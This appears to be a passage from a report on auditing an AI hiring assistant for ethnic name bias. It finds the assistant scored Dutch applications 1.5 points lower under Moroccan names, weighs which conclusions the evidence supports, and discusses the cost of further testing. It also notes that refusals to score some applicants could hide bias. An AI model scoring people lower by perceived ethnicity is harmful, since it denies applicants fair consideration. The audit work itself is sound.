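> In November 2026, this version of the assistant scored Dutch-language applications for 20 jobs an average of 1.5 points lower under names it classified as Moroccan than under Dutch names. A sentence about the applicant's background made no clear difference. In the United States, we found no clear difference between Black and White names, and an average penalty of more than 0.8 points for Black names is unlikely.

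Several stronger claims would go beyond the evidence:

- **"The assistant is fair to Black Americans."** The company tested two cues on 20 jobs, and small penalties could have escaped it. It has no results for real applicants.
- **"The assistant penalises people for being Moroccan."** It penalises the names. Since the cover letters made no clear difference, the cause might be something else the names suggest, such as religion or class, or even their spelling.
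- **"Moroccan applicants lose interviews because of their names."** A 1.5-point penalty matters only to applicants near the cut-off, so the company would need to report interview rates as well.
- **"The assistant is more biased in the Netherlands."** The groups, jobs and languages all differ between the two tests.

The company could test whether language affects the results by translating the applications and running all the names in both languages. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) similarly gave eleven models the same scenarios in English and Mandarin and correlated the biases. A low correlation would mean that a model's bias depends on the language. The study also reported refusals separately. That would matter here too, because an assistant that declined to score some Moroccan applicants would look fairer if the company dropped those cases.

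Testing the names, cover letters and translations would take about 12,000 requests. Lo paid $57 for 9,945 requests, so the company would spend about $70 at the same price, far less than on the recruiters' ratings. Staff time would cost more than either. The company would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or its instructions, or when its supplier did so without notice.

Gautam and colleagues consider such tests only marginally acceptable. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would probably ask why the company treats religion and class as alternatives to ethnicity, when being seen as Moroccan in the Netherlands may involve both. More data can't settle that question, but the company can say which view it takes. Either way, the assistant gives the same application a lower score under a Moroccan name, which is reason enough to fix the assistant.
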